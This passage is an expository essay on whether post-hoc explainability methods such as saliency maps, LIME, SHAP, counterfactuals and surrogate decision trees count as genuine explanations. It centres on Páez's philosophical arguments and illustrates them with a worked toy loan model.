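# Whether post-hoc explainability methods for machine learning give genuine explanations

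## What do post-hoc methods produce, and what counts as an explanation?

Post-hoc explainability methods are meant to show why a trained machine-learning model gives the outputs it does. A bank might use one to tell an applicant why a credit model turned her down, and a hospital might use one to see which part of a scan led a model to report a tumour. The methods leave the model unchanged and produce a heat map over the image, a bar chart of scores, a sentence about what would have changed the result, or a second, simpler model. Computer scientists call all of these explanations, but some philosophers of science doubt that they are. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020; journal version 2019) argued that they have none of the features by which philosophers have traditionally recognised an explanation.

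### Models that nobody can read

A model here is a mathematical function that takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, called features, and returns an output $f(x)$, such as a probability or a credit score. The designers choose a general form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a training algorithm tunes these until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes the resulting rule by hand. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, contrast this with older, rule-based programs, whose creators determine the predictions, while the creators of a learning system specify only how it learns to make them.

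A model is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even when they know its parameters. Even a small model can be opaque. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a neural network with 40 neurons and 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student, and they judged its internal state hard to convey. The philosopher Paul Humphreys attributes this kind of opacity to the number of relevant steps, which is more than a human can follow in reasonable time. Beisbart and Räz apply his account to neural networks and add that even scientists who know every weight cannot easily match the activity of the neurons to anything people recognise in the data.

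One alternative to post-hoc explanation is to build a readable model, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. As Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." But a readable model is often less accurate, and for some tasks nobody knows how to build one. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer readable models wherever they are feasible, but concede that there is no known readable design for large language models, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 70.6% had used feature attribution, a family of methods that score how much each input feature contributed to one output.

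### Heat maps and scores

For images, an attribution takes the form of a saliency map: a heat map with one score per pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compute theirs from slopes. If a model's score for the class "dog" were a plain weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A real network is nothing like a weighted sum, but near any one image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, in the way that a straight line approximates a curve near a point. The weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the class score $S_c$ with respect to the pixels:

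$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max_{k} |w_{ijk}|$$

Here $M_{ij}$ is the brightness of the map at row $i$ and column $j$, and $k$ runs over the colour channels. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map. Its bright spots mark the pixels where a small change would affect the score most.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability the network gave to the correct label at each position. In a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, that probability fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's top label became "tennis ball". The resulting occlusion map shows the effect of hiding an entire patch, whereas a gradient map shows the effect of a tiny change to a single pixel. Both are displayed as heat maps, so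 a user could easily mistake an occlusion map for a gradient map.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, works on text and tables as well as images. Its inventors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, begin by redescribing the input as a row of switches, one for each word of a text or each patch of an image. The program flips random subsets of the switches off, runs the opaque model on every variant, and then fits a simple model to the results, counting variants near the original more heavily. That simple model is a surrogate, a stand-in that imitates the opaque one, in this case only in the neighbourhood of one input. Formally, LIME looks for

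$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $f$ is the opaque model, $g$ a candidate from a class $G$ of simple models, $z'$ a setting of the switches, $z$ the variant input it stands for, and $\pi_x(z)$ a weight that shrinks as $z$ gets further from $x$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ nearby. The penalty $\Omega$ keeps $g$ short; for text, it rules out any $g$ that uses more than a fixed number of words.

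LIME shows the user a few words or symptoms with bars beside them. The paper that introduced it gives the example of a model that diagnoses flu, where LIME lists sneezing and headache as counting towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. The paper also applies LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. For one post, the words with bars included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class, so the classifier had picked up an accident of the data set. Whether or not the bar chart counts as an explanation, it exposed this fault, which could not be seen from the accuracy figure.

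SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, borrows its scores from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide the winnings of a team among its members when the value of each depends on who else is playing. SHAP treats the features as the team and the model's output as the winnings. It needs a function $v(S)$ for what the model would output if only the features in the set $S$ were known, and the score of feature $i$ is then

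$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

with $N$ the set of all $d$ features. The bracket is the difference feature $i$ makes when it joins the features in $S$, and the fraction weights the differences so that $\phi_i$ is their average over every order in which the features could arrive. On the screen, a chart starts from a base value, the average output with no features known, and each feature pushes the total up or down until it reaches the actual output.

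These scores are appealing because they come with a uniqueness proof. Lundberg and Lee require that the scores and the base value add up to the output, that absent features score zero, and that a feature's score never fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes the same amount or more. Exactly one set of additive scores meets all three requirements, once someone has defined what it means for a feature to be absent.

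### A loan decision in numbers

A toy model shows what information the scores contain and what they leave out. Suppose a bank's model outputs 1 (lend) if an applicant has a high income and no past default, and 0 otherwise. Let $x_1 = 1$ for a high income and $x_2 = 1$ for no past default, with 0 otherwise, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. The applicant meets both conditions, so her input is $(1,1)$. The baseline for comparison is someone who meets neither, $(0,0)$, and an "absent" feature takes its baseline value.

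With no features present, $v(\varnothing) = f(0,0) = 0$. With income alone, $f(1,0) = 0$, and with the clean record alone, $f(0,1) = 0$. With both, $f(1,1) = 1$. So the Shapley value of income is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and by symmetry the clean record also gets $\tfrac{1}{2}$. If income arrives first it changes nothing, and if it arrives second it secures the loan, so on average it earns half the credit.

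If the bank instead lends to applicants with a high income *or* a clean record, income secures the loan when it is added first and adds nothing when it is added second, so its average contribution is again $\tfrac{1}{2}$. A rule that awards half a point for each condition also gives $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}$. The scores are the same even though the policies are very different for the applicant, who would lose the loan after a single default under the original rule but keep it under the "or" rule.

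The attributions change with the baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) apply Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up slopes along a straight path from the baseline to the input, to the same function. From $(0,0)$ it also gives $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}$. From $(1,0)$, a person with a high income and a past default, both it and the Shapley formula give 0 and 1. Sarpong and Commey regard neither result as a mistake, because each compares the applicant with a different baseline, and the applicant differs from the high-income person only in having no past default.

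Other reasonable rules give different numbers. Resetting one feature at a time to zero, as in an occlusion map, drops the output from 1 to 0 in both cases, so each feature scores 1. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) builds attributions up from functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. It also starts by giving 1 to each feature that lies within its side of the box, before rescaling. The paper notes that the field has reached no consensus on what a correct explanation would be. A LIME-style linear surrogate has a further problem, because no weighted sum reproduces an "and". The least-squares fit to the four possible applicants, weighted equally, is $-\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$, which predicts $\tfrac{3}{4}$ for the applicant to whom the model gives 1.

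### Counterfactuals and stand-in trees

A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened had something been different. The standard example from Wachter and colleagues concerns a person whom a lender refuses on an income of £30,000 and who would have got the loan on £45,000. They define a counterfactual explanation by a template: the model returned this score because certain variables had these values, and had those variables had other values, with everything else constant, it would have returned that score instead. To find the nearest such alternative $x'$ to an input $x$, they solve

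$$\underset{x'}{\arg\min}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ a measure of distance. Raising $\lambda$ forces the model's output towards $y'$, while $d$ holds the changes down.

The counterfactual depends heavily on the choice of $d$. When Wachter and colleagues used ordinary squared distance on their law-school network, the search tended to change grade averages, which span a narrow range, and in one case it raised a student's average from 2.7 to 8.4. They then divided the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread and added up the results. With this distance, the grade averages stayed the same and the statements became short. According to one, a student who scored 28 on the entrance exam would have had an average predicted grade if they had scored 33.5 and been white. This shows that the prediction for this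 student depended on race. As Wachter and colleagues point out, however, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race played no part.

In the loan example, counterfactuals show whether the approved applicant needed both of her advantages, which the Shapley values do not show. Under the "and" rule, either of the two nearest alternatives, a low income or a past default, would have led to her rejection. Under the "or" rule, she would have been rejected only with both a low income and a past default.

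A surrogate decision tree aims at the whole model and not at one decision. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, first estimate what typical inputs look like from the training data. Their algorithm generates fresh inputs of that sort, asks the opaque model to label them, and grows a tree by choosing, at each branch, the question that best separates the labels. It draws new inputs for every branch, so that the lower questions do not rest on a handful of cases. From a model that predicts diabetes risk from 384 features of a patient's record, they extracted a tree with 31 nodes. They score a tree $T$ for classification by its fidelity, the share of test inputs on which it agrees with the model:

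$$\frac{1}{|X_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x \in X_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}\bigl[T(x) = f(x)\bigr]$$

The idea goes back at least to TREPAN, a tree-extracting algorithm that Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1996. *Concept Tree* (2019), which builds on TREPAN, describes the usual division of labour. The opaque model makes the classifications and the tree is used to explain them, so the flow chart that a customer reads is never what decided her case.

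For the loan model, a tree with two questions ("Is income high?", "Any past default?") reproduces the rule completely and has a fidelity of 1. A computer could reach the same decisions by multiplying $x_1$ and $x_2$, by taking the smaller of the two, or by looking the answer up in a list of four entries. The tree agrees with each of these procedures in every case, but none of them follows its sequence of questions. Agreement in outputs therefore does not establish the claim by Bastani and colleagues that a tree which approximates the model well mirrors the computation inside it.

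### What philosophers ask of an explanation

The inventors of these methods define "explanation" differently. Ribeiro and colleagues define explaining a prediction as presenting "textual or visual artifacts that provide qualitative understanding" of how the parts of the input relate to the output. Lundberg and Lee count any interpretable approximation of a model as an explanation model. Wachter and colleagues look for whatever helps a person act on a decision or contest it. Most papers offer no formal definition. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to review 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found a formal definition in only 11% of them.

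Philosophers of science distinguish the explanandum, which is what is to be explained, from the explanans, which is what does the explaining. If the explanandum is that a metal bar grew longer, the explanans might be that somebody heated it and that metals expand when heated. In the loan case, the explanandum is that the model output 1 for this applicant. This is a fact about the model, separate from whether she will repay or whether the bank ought to lend to her. Páez compares such an explanandum to the outcome of a scientific experiment, and up to this point he sees no difference between someone trying to explain a model and a natural scientist.

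On the traditional view, the explanans and explanandum both consist of propositions. A proposition is something that can be true or false, usually expressed by a sentence such as "the applicant has no past default". A patch of red on a heat map, taken alone, doesn't express a proposition. The traditional view also includes factivity, the requirement that the explanans and explanandum both be true. The usual argument for factivity, which Páez gives, is that without it, the old theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston would count as a genuine explanation of fire.

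Accounts of explanation differ over what an explanation must contain. The modern debate began with explanation by law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Carl Hempel gave the most influential statement of this view, on which one explains an event by deducing it from true statements that include at least one law of nature. Statistical explanations cite factors that make the event more or less probable, and causal explanations name what brought it about. Mechanistic explanations describe the parts of a system, what each part does, and how together they produce the event. The philosopher James Woodward developed an approach based on counterfactual dependence, which shows how the event would have differed had something else been different. On the rough version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific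 Explanation*, a factor explains an event if both occurred, the event would not have occurred without the factor, and the factor has some chance of leading to such an event on further occasions.

All these accounts leave out the audience. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) contrasts theories on which an explanation is the correct answer to a question with pragmatic theories, on which it is a good answer for somebody to give to a particular audience. A visualisation is not an explanation under the first kind of theory. The paper favours the pragmatic kind for machine learning because the aim is for the user to understand, but it acknowledges that it is difficult to keep "good for this audience" from becoming merely subjective.

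There are several kinds of understanding. Understanding-why is grasping why one particular thing happened, such as why a model gave a certain output. It takes more than memorizing the correct answer. Páez describes a man who has often heard that greenhouse gases warm the earth but could not begin to say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped. This man knows why the earth is warming without understanding why. Objectual understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a system, such as a whole model, depend on one another. Functional understanding is a grasp of what a system is for and how its outputs vary with its inputs, without any grasp of its mechanism. For example, the owner of an alarm clock has functional understanding if she knows that it beeps because she set it for seven, even if she does not know that a circuit has just connected the buzzer to the battery.

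These kinds of understanding matter to the dispute because a person may be able to understand something without having an explanation of it. Hempel treated understanding as a psychological by-product of having an explanation. Many philosophers of science have since abandoned that view, and Beisbart and Räz note that objectual understanding, unlike understanding-why, may not require an explanation. If so, a heat map could fail as an explanation and still give its user some understanding.

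### Three conditions in one phrase

On the traditional view, a genuine explanation must meet three conditions: the explanans has propositional form, it is true, and it has the right structure, meaning that it cites a law, a cause, a mechanism or whatever else the preferred account of explanation requires. The output of a post-hoc method can meet some of these conditions but not others.

A saliency map can match the model's gradient at every pixel and still lack propositional form, since it is not a claim until someone adds a caption. "The model adds half a point for a high income and half a point for a clean record" has propositional form and gives a definite rule from which the loan decision follows, but it is false of a model that requires both. "Measured from a baseline of $(0,0)$, the Shapley value of income is one half" is a true proposition about the loan model, but it lacks structure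 because it gives an average over hypothetical arrivals and is true of the "and" rule, the "or" rule and the half-point rule.

A defender of these methods would have to answer each kind of complaint differently. Adding a sentence under a heat map may answer the complaint that it is only a picture. If a surrogate misdescribes the model, the remedy is to fit it more closely, where possible. Neither change would help defend the loan model's Shapley values, because they are already exact and easy to put into words.

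## What did Páez argue in 2019?

On the traditional philosophical view, a genuine explanation has propositional form, is true and has the right structure. Páez bases his case mainly on the truth requirement. He argues that nobody can truthfully explain, in this sense, why an opaque model gives a particular output, and he recommends that researchers aim for understanding instead. He thinks people can reach understanding by means that are partly false or that contain no sentences.

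Some philosophers deny that understanding can be separated from explanation. Michael Strevens holds that scientific understanding always involves explanation, and Kareem Khalifa holds that a good theory of explanation already covers everything philosophically relevant about understanding. Páez leaves open whether they are right about science. He replies that even if they are, their view applies to machine learning only if the explanations available there are of the same kind as scientific ones.

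### Truth, audience and trust

Páez gives three reasons for turning away from explanation, the first of which is factivity. Objective theories of explanation, whether based on laws, causes or probabilities, assume that a researcher can access a thing's inner workings or everything that affects its behaviour. Páez argues that nobody can do this with a deep neural network. Inspecting the training data and every weight does not help, because no one can trace a success or a failure to a particular path through the network's hidden layers, the layers of artificial neurons between input and output. He grants that people can truthfully explain what a model is for and how its designers built it, but this does not account for any single decision.

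Part of his support for this is weak, namely his claim that many opaque models are stochastic because chance enters into the choice of data and into training. Chance in training only affects which model training produces. Páez himself writes in a later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, that a trained network does not behave stochastically. His remaining argument is that the computation is too complex for people to find and follow a complete true account of it.

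Statements from a post-hoc method can still be true under that argument. For example, anyone with access to the model can check whether "The model would have approved you on £45,000" is true by entering the new income. Páez deals with such statements in a footnote. He holds that an explanation answers "Why p?" or "Why p rather than q?" by stating facts. A counterfactual describes changes that would have brought about q, so he does not count it as an explanation even when it is true. His case against counterfactual methods therefore needs an extra premise about which questions an explanation answers, and a follower of Woodward would not accept it.

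His second reason is that audiences differ. In the sciences, a novice can become an expert and master the field's best explanations, but nobody expects a doctor or parole officer who uses an opaque model to become a computer scientist. Yet researchers often build explanatory models for themselves, a habit that Tim Miller and colleagues call "the inmates running the asylum". Páez endorses their remedy of drawing on psychology and philosophy.

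This is a good reason to study users, but less clearly a reason to give up on explanation. Knoks and Raleigh (2022), in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, report and agree with an objection by the philosopher Juan Durán that applies here. Durán separates the structure of an explanation from the practical task of giving it to someone. A physicist may tell a child and a colleague different things about why the sky is blue, but she draws both from the same explanation.

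The third reason concerns trust. The inventors of LIME and others have argued that users need an explanation of a decision before they can trust it. Páez imagines the best case, in which the model has a long record of accuracy and the user has a clear post-hoc explanation. She may still decline to rely on the model, because trust involves deciding to accept an output and act on it, and that decision depends on her goals, resources and aversion to risk. And few people want to know the mechanism behind a book recommendation from Amazon, where a mistake does little harm. So an explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. But this would hold even if every explanation were true, so only the argument from factivity gives a reason to deny that these outputs are explanations.

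### Orreries, subway maps and models that are "true enough"

Páez takes his first alternative from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who pointed out that much causal knowledge comes from observing and handling things and stays tacit. Someone who watches an orrery, a mechanical model of the planets, may come to understand why a planet sometimes seems to move backwards across the sky, but may be unable to put it into words. Moving a lever and watching what happens gives the same sort of knowledge and also shows which states the system can get into.

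People can also come to understand something without causal information. Darwin argued for natural selection by analogy with how breeders select animals. A logic textbook teaches the rules of deduction through examples, and students rely on the examples less as they learn to apply the rules to new problems. A subway map makes the network easier to understand by misplacing the tunnels and altering the distances between stations, though it must still show the right number of lines, stations and intersections.

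Páez borrows the phrase "true enough" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who uses it for scientific models that are approximately true, or wrong only in irrelevant respects or in cases nobody cares about. Whether a model is true enough depends on what someone wants it for. More cautious philosophers accept that understanding can rest on some falsehoods as long as the central propositions are true. Elgin drops that requirement, and Páez leans toward her view.

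Páez finds each of these routes in machine learning. LIME lets a user change an input and see how the output changes. In 1999 Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed that a medical model show the doctor the training cases it treats as most similar to the patient, since doctors already argue from cases. Surrogate models, which he calls interpretative models, serve the same role as scientific models.

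Páez is as strict with post-hoc methods that produce sentences as with those that produce pictures. Lack of propositional form is not his main objection to heat maps, since he counts diagrams, which also lack it, among the aids to understanding. Some systems state in ordinary language which features mattered most to a decision, and he grants that these texts come closer than anything else in the field to the causal explanations of science and everyday life. He still puts "explanations" in quotation marks because he denies that the texts are factive, or true, however plausible they sound. Ehsan and colleagues, whose work he cites, even suggest that a system may offer rationalisations, as people do when pressed for reasons they cannot access. Páez does not test any particular text generator, and his denial rests on the general argument about access.

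Páez thinks a good surrogate should fit the original model as closely as possible, come with a frank account of where it fails, and make sense to its intended user in the time she has. He does not accept an aid just because it leaves the user feeling enlightened. Truth still matters to him, but he treats it as a matter of degree and weighs it against ease of comprehension.

### Why understanding one decision takes some grasp of the model

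Researchers usually separate understanding a decision from understanding the model that made it. These goals seem to correspond to understanding-why and objectual understanding. Páez argues, following the philosopher Stephen Grimm, that the first is a local form of the second. In his example about global warming, a person has to know something about the structure and chemistry of the atmosphere to say how an eruption on the scale of Krakatoa would affect temperatures. Answering what-if questions about one event requires knowledge of the system in which it happens, so Páez concludes that understanding a model's decision requires some understanding of the model.

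The loan example from the first section supports Páez's argument. The applicant cannot tell from her two scores of one half whether a single default would lead the bank to refuse her the loan. She could tell if she knew the bank's rule, which applies to every applicant.

Most epistemologists think understanding-why is factive but objectual understanding need not be. If they are right, one cannot simply be a small-scale version of the other. Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a man who believes that vandals burned down his house when the cause was faulty wiring. He clearly does not understand why it burned down. Páez answers with an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be absurd to deny that she can understand why the bridge fell. Páez infers that understanding-why is factive only in simple cases, where someone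 can list all the relevant causes, and that machine learning is not such a case.

The two examples differ in what is false, though. Pritchard's man is wrong about the cause, while the engineer may well be right about it (a cracked beam, say) and rely on a theory whose error is too small to matter for a bridge. Her case shows that understanding-why survives harmless error in the background theory, but not that a person can understand a decision while mistaken about what produced it. If a surrogate attributes a decision to a feature the model never used, its reader is wrong about the cause, like the man who suspects vandals.

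That leaves functional understanding, the kind the alarm-clock owner has. It has one real attraction: there is evidence that people find functional reasoning less demanding than reasoning about mechanisms. But to settle for it, Páez thinks, is largely to give up on explaining why a model does what it does and to trust it like an oracle. He has several arguments:

- The data a model meets in use may come to differ from the data it learned from, a problem known as dataset shift. A record of which outputs went with which inputs does not reveal whether the model has picked up a pattern that will last.
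- Designers who aim at functional understanding are more likely to tailor their methods to what users expect, and so to oversimplify.
- When a decision does unexpected harm, nobody can assign blame from a record of past accuracy. Someone has to find out why the model went wrong.

Páez adds that users who tinker with inputs are forming generalisations on "a very weak inductive base", not reasoning counterfactually, because true counterfactual reasoning starts from knowledge of how the model works. He therefore faults model-agnostic methods, which only query the model, for not even trying to open the black box. He prefers surrogate models.

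### The same likeness, the opposite lesson

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, also think that surrogates resemble scientific models. Newtonian physics works well for most everyday engineering purposes, and experts know that it breaks down at very large and very small scales. They warn that a layperson who receives a simplified model of a lender's system does not know where that model breaks down, and may take it for a description of how the system works.

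They borrow an example from Miller to show how a linear surrogate goes wrong. Someone thinks a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If she learns that it has three wings, she will assume it lost one, but if it has two, she may decide it is a fly. She will call it a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. A linear surrogate can't represent these judgments with a single weight for wings and a single weight for legs. The choice of baseline causes similar trouble with images. If a method compares each pixel with plain grey, grey pixels seem to have no effect, and if it compares them with a blurred copy of the image, the model seems to ignore colour.

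Mittelstadt and colleagues look instead to how people explain things to one another. Miller's review of the psychological literature found that everyday explanations are contrastive (why this and not that?), select one or two causes out of many, and take the form of an exchange. Counterfactuals like those of Wachter and colleagues fit this pattern better. They are also exact, because a program can compute the alternative input and run it through the model itself rather than an approximation. But a single alternative may be irrelevant to what the recipient wants to know.

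Páez writes that his view of the comparison with scientific models is "exactly the opposite" of Mittelstadt and colleagues', but the two views are closer than that suggests. Both sides insist that users know a surrogate's limits, and Mittelstadt and colleagues call surrogates a "do it yourself kit" with which trained people can answer their own what-if questions. In a later handbook chapter, *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt describes them as tools from which people derive explanatory statements. The two sides differ mainly over whom the method should serve. Mittelstadt and colleagues have in mind a person who wants to contest one refusal, and an exact counterfactual is usually more useful to her than a decision tree that may be wrong about her case. Páez wants an objective grasp of the model, and a single counterfactual is far too little for that.

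Knoks and Raleigh arrange the philosophical debate on a line from optimists to pessimists:

| Position | Who | View of post-hoc methods |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist end | Páez; Will Fleisher | Simplified models give understanding although they are not fully faithful; Fleisher compares LIME with idealised models in science |
| Next | Emily Sullivan | Opacity need not prevent understanding, but learning about the world from a network takes evidence that links it to the world |
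| Further along | Juan Durán | A surrogate explains only if someone spells out its formal connection to the original model |
| Pessimist end | Durán and Karin Jongsma; Boris Babic and colleagues | In medicine these outputs give false assurance, and proven reliability is a better ground for trust |

The optimist label fits only half of Páez's position. Knoks and Raleigh define optimists as people who see no barrier to genuine explanation and understanding, but Páez denies that genuine explanation is possible here. He also defends understanding-why, not just the objectual understanding they credit him with defending. He uses the example of the engineer and her bridge to argue that understanding-why need not be factive.

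Knoks and Raleigh side with the optimists in principle but raise a difficulty that bears directly on the subway map analogy. Economists, physicists and mapmakers know what their simplifications leave out. A mapmaker, for example, can compare her straight lines with the real tunnels. Nobody has that kind of independent understanding of a neural network, so nobody can tell in which respects a surrogate simplifies it or when the missing parts will start to matter. Testing how often a surrogate agrees with the network helps, but only for inputs like those in the test. It is hard to tell whether a surrogate is true enough without the kind of access that, on Páez's own account, people lack.

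### Surrogate trees leave the box closed too

Páez's preference for surrogates over model-agnostic methods is hard to justify by his own definitions. Bastani and colleagues' algorithm fits a decision tree to the opaque model's outputs and never uses the model's weights. The resulting tree relates features to decisions, which provides functional understanding by the 2019 definition. Objectual understanding would require grasping the model's own parts, and nothing in the fitting procedure ties the tree's branches to those parts.

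Páez names linear approximations and decision trees as the two most common classes of interpretative model, the kind he favours. But a few pages later he puts LIME, which fits a linear approximation, among the methods that offer only functional understanding. Gradient-based saliency maps are also hard to classify. Computing them requires the network's weights, so in a sense they do use the model's internals, but a gradient still only describes how the output varies with the input.

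Páez concedes most of this in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024), which deals with surrogates simple enough for non-experts, such as short rule lists and small trees. He uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. A surrogate, he writes, carries information only about what the system computes. It has no structural similarity to its target and may not even use the same features. To have objectual understanding of a model, a person must now grasp how it maps inputs to outputs and be able to match those inputs and outputs to things in the world, which is very close to what Páez found inadequate in 2019.

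There is still a narrower distinction between global and local methods. A tree covers the whole range of inputs, a LIME chart covers the neighbourhood of one input, and a counterfactual gives one alternative. In the loan example, a tree distinguishes the "and" rule from the "or" rule, while the Shapley scores do not. This is a good reason to prefer a tree where one fits well, but it does not support the arguments about dataset shift and blame. A tree fitted to inputs that resemble the old data is untested on new kinds of input, and an unexpected decision may well be one on which the tree and the model disagree. A tree can expose a model's reliance on an accidental feature that will soon stop being useful, but LIME did the same when it turned up the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier.

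A further problem is that two of the three examples Páez analyses in detail support replacing opaque models, which is a different proposal from understanding them through surrogates. Only the tree of Bastani and colleagues imitates an opaque model. Letham and colleagues learned their short lists of if-then rules, which predict the risk of stroke, directly from patient data. Jung and colleagues used 165,000 decisions on whether to release defendants before trial to build a checklist with just two features, age and previous failure to appear in court. It did as well as random forests (models that pool many decision trees) trained on 64 features. However, a checklist can match a forest's overall performance and still differ from it on particular defendants, so a defendant may not learn from the checklist why the forest recommended holding him.

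### Understanding as successful use

Even if nobody can check a surrogate against the model's inner workings, one can still check what people can do with it. Páez takes this approach in *Axe the X in XAI*, a chapter he posted as a preprint on 1 March 2024. It appears in *Philosophy of Science for Machine Learning*, an open-access collection edited by Durán and Pozzi, which Springer dated 2026 but released as an e-book on 8 December 2025. Páez disputes the claim by Erasmus and colleagues that standard accounts of explanation apply to neural networks, and he proposes replacing the label "explainable AI" with "understandable AI".

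Páez now treats understanding as a success concept, meaning that a person understands a system if she can use what she knows about it successfully. The idea comes from the philosophers Henk de Regt, Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski. The main test is whether she can say what would have happened had things been different and how to bring about a change she wants. Being able to repair a system, profit from it or game it also counts. The standard varies with the user and the period. For example, seventeenth-century thinkers found mechanics intelligible only if bodies acted on each other by contact, but later thinkers accepted action at a distance because Newton's theory was successful. One attraction of this account is that researchers can test understanding by watching what people do, without guessing what they are thinking.

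Kuorikoski and Ylikoski require explanations to be true. Páez drops this requirement because he thinks many counterfactuals are impossible to verify and depend on theories that nobody can fully confirm. That is a fair point about climates and economies, but it is much less persuasive about a trained model, where anyone with access can change the input and look at the output. His definition still requires the inferences that users draw from an explanation to be correct, which is easier to check than whether the explanation itself is true. For example, if the approved applicant sees her two scores of one half and infers that a past default would only have halved her chances, she is wrong under the "and" rule.

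It is less clear that the new definition favours surrogates over local methods, as Páez wants it to. Wachter and colleagues offered counterfactuals, a local method, to help people act "rather than merely understand". If successful use counts as understanding, an applicant who follows a counterfactual by raising her income to £45,000 and gets the loan has understood something. Páez objects that she learns how to change the output but not why it changes, and that many such methods treat features as causally independent. An applicant who raises her income by changing jobs also shortens her time with her employer, which may lower her score in the lender's model.

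But surrogate trees have both faults too. A tree fitted to a network's outputs does not show why the network responds as it does, and Páez admits that simple surrogates do not by themselves supply the missing causal information. A better reply for him is that success must extend to new cases. He cites experiments in which people who saw the outputs of local methods were poor at predicting what a model would do next. By that test, methods have to be ranked by experiments with users, and a heat map that helped people predict a model's outputs would count as giving them understanding.

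## Can a picture be an explanation?

A philosopher who requires explanations to consist of propositions can reject a heat map without checking whether it is accurate. Hempel's account gives the clearest reason for the requirement, since it treats an explanation as an argument. For the loan decision, the argument might be: the model outputs 1 for every applicant with a high income and no past default; this applicant has a high income and no past default; so the model outputs 1 for her. Anyone can deny either premise, and if both are true, the conclusion must be too. If the bank instead shows her two bright squares labelled "income" and "past record", she has no premises to deny or to derive the conclusion from.

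The idea that pictures cannot be true has a long history. Mößner (2018), in *Visual Representations in Science*, traces part of it to the logician Gottlob Frege, who held that only the sense of a sentence can be true and that people who call a picture true are really talking about some sentence. The art historian Ernst Gombrich thought that pictures can no more be true or false than statements can be red or green. Mößner finds the resulting attitude lopsided, because philosophers accept that a scientist can learn things by looking at an image, but many of them are reluctant to let her use the image in an argument.

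Hempel's model has lost much of its authority. Perini (2005) points out in *Explanation in two dimensions* that it excludes some genuine explanations and admits arguments whose premises are irrelevant to what they are meant to explain. But an explanation still has to be the sort of thing that can be right or wrong, because it answers a why-question. Anyone who claims that pictures can explain therefore needs to show that a picture can be wrong.

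### Diagrams with a grammar

Perini's example is F1 ATPase, an enzyme that makes ATP, the molecule that directly powers many processes in cells. The enzyme has three chemically identical subunits. At any moment one is "loose" and picks up the raw materials, one is "tight" and holds them so closely that they join to form ATP, and one is "open" and releases the ATP. When energy arrives, all three change state together, from loose to tight, tight to open, and open to loose. Biologists draw this with three kinds of arc, one for each state. Arcs that touch belong to the same enzyme, and arrows stand for changes of state.

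The symbols in the diagram and their arrangement have fixed meanings, so anyone who knows the rules can put the diagram into words. A diagram of this kind can therefore be true or false. If a biologist used the same symbols to draw three loose subunits turning into three tight ones, she would be proposing a mistaken hypothesis, which conflicts with the accepted model.

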